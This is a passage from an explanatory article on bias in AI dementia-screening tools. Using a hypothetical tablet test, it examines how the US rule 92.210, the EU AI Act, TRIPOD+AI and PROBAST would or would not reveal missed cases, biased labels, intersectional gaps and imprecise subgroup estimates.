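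Comparisons of AUC between groups were somewhat common, so some authors looked for differences without discussing what they meant for fairness. Groups with similar AUCs can have very different error rates, as the earlier example of two education groups showed.

Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about how best to use fairness measures. Their review does not break down results by education or directly cover dementia research. They searched for papers in November 2023, five months before TRIPOD+AI came out, so the result is a baseline and not evidence that the guideline failed.

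### The rules applied to an imagined screening tool

The table shows how far each set of requirements would help to reveal the problems with a hypothetical tablet test for people over 60. The test combines a memory score with years of schooling and a short questionnaire about digital skill, but does not use age. Its labels come from memory clinics that diagnose impairment with a single cutoff on the raw score of a paper test, and everyone in the training data could already use a tablet.

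| Problem | US rule (92.210) | EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Reporting guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| More missed cases among older people | Banned if discriminatory, but no specific duty to look | Bias check should find it | Visible if authors report results by age |
| More missed cases among people with less schooling | Not covered, unless it also harms a protected group | Covered as a risk to health | Visible if authors report results by schooling |
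| No inexperienced tablet users in the data | Unlikely to come to light | Data must represent the intended users | Visible in the description of participants |
| Labels that mistake low schooling for illness | Unlikely to come to light | Found only if the developer questions the labels | Easy to miss |

Biased labels are the hardest problem to detect. Under TRIPOD+AI, developers should report whether the outcome was assessed consistently across groups, and a developer could truthfully say that every clinic used the same test and cutoff. But that uniform cutoff causes the bias, as in the earlier example. Subgroup results would not reveal the bias either, because they depend on the same labels.

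PROBAST's question about predictors in the outcome definition would not necessarily reveal the bias from schooling either. The clinics used a paper test and the tool uses a tablet test, so the tool's score is not part of the outcome definition. An assessor would have to recognise that schooling affects both tests. Expert diagnoses for a sample of people at each level of schooling could reveal the bias, but neither the guidelines nor the AI Act specifically requires them.

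Problems that affect combinations of characteristics are also easy to overlook. A tool might have equal error rates at each level of schooling and at each level of digital skill, but still miss many graduates who have never used a tablet. A developer could report both sets of subgroup results without revealing this.

Even the right subgroup may be too small to give a precise estimate. If the test data contain 25 ill people with little schooling and the tool detects 20 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 91%. The developer would have followed the guideline on reporting subgroup results, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the tool misses one in ten of these patients or more than one in three.
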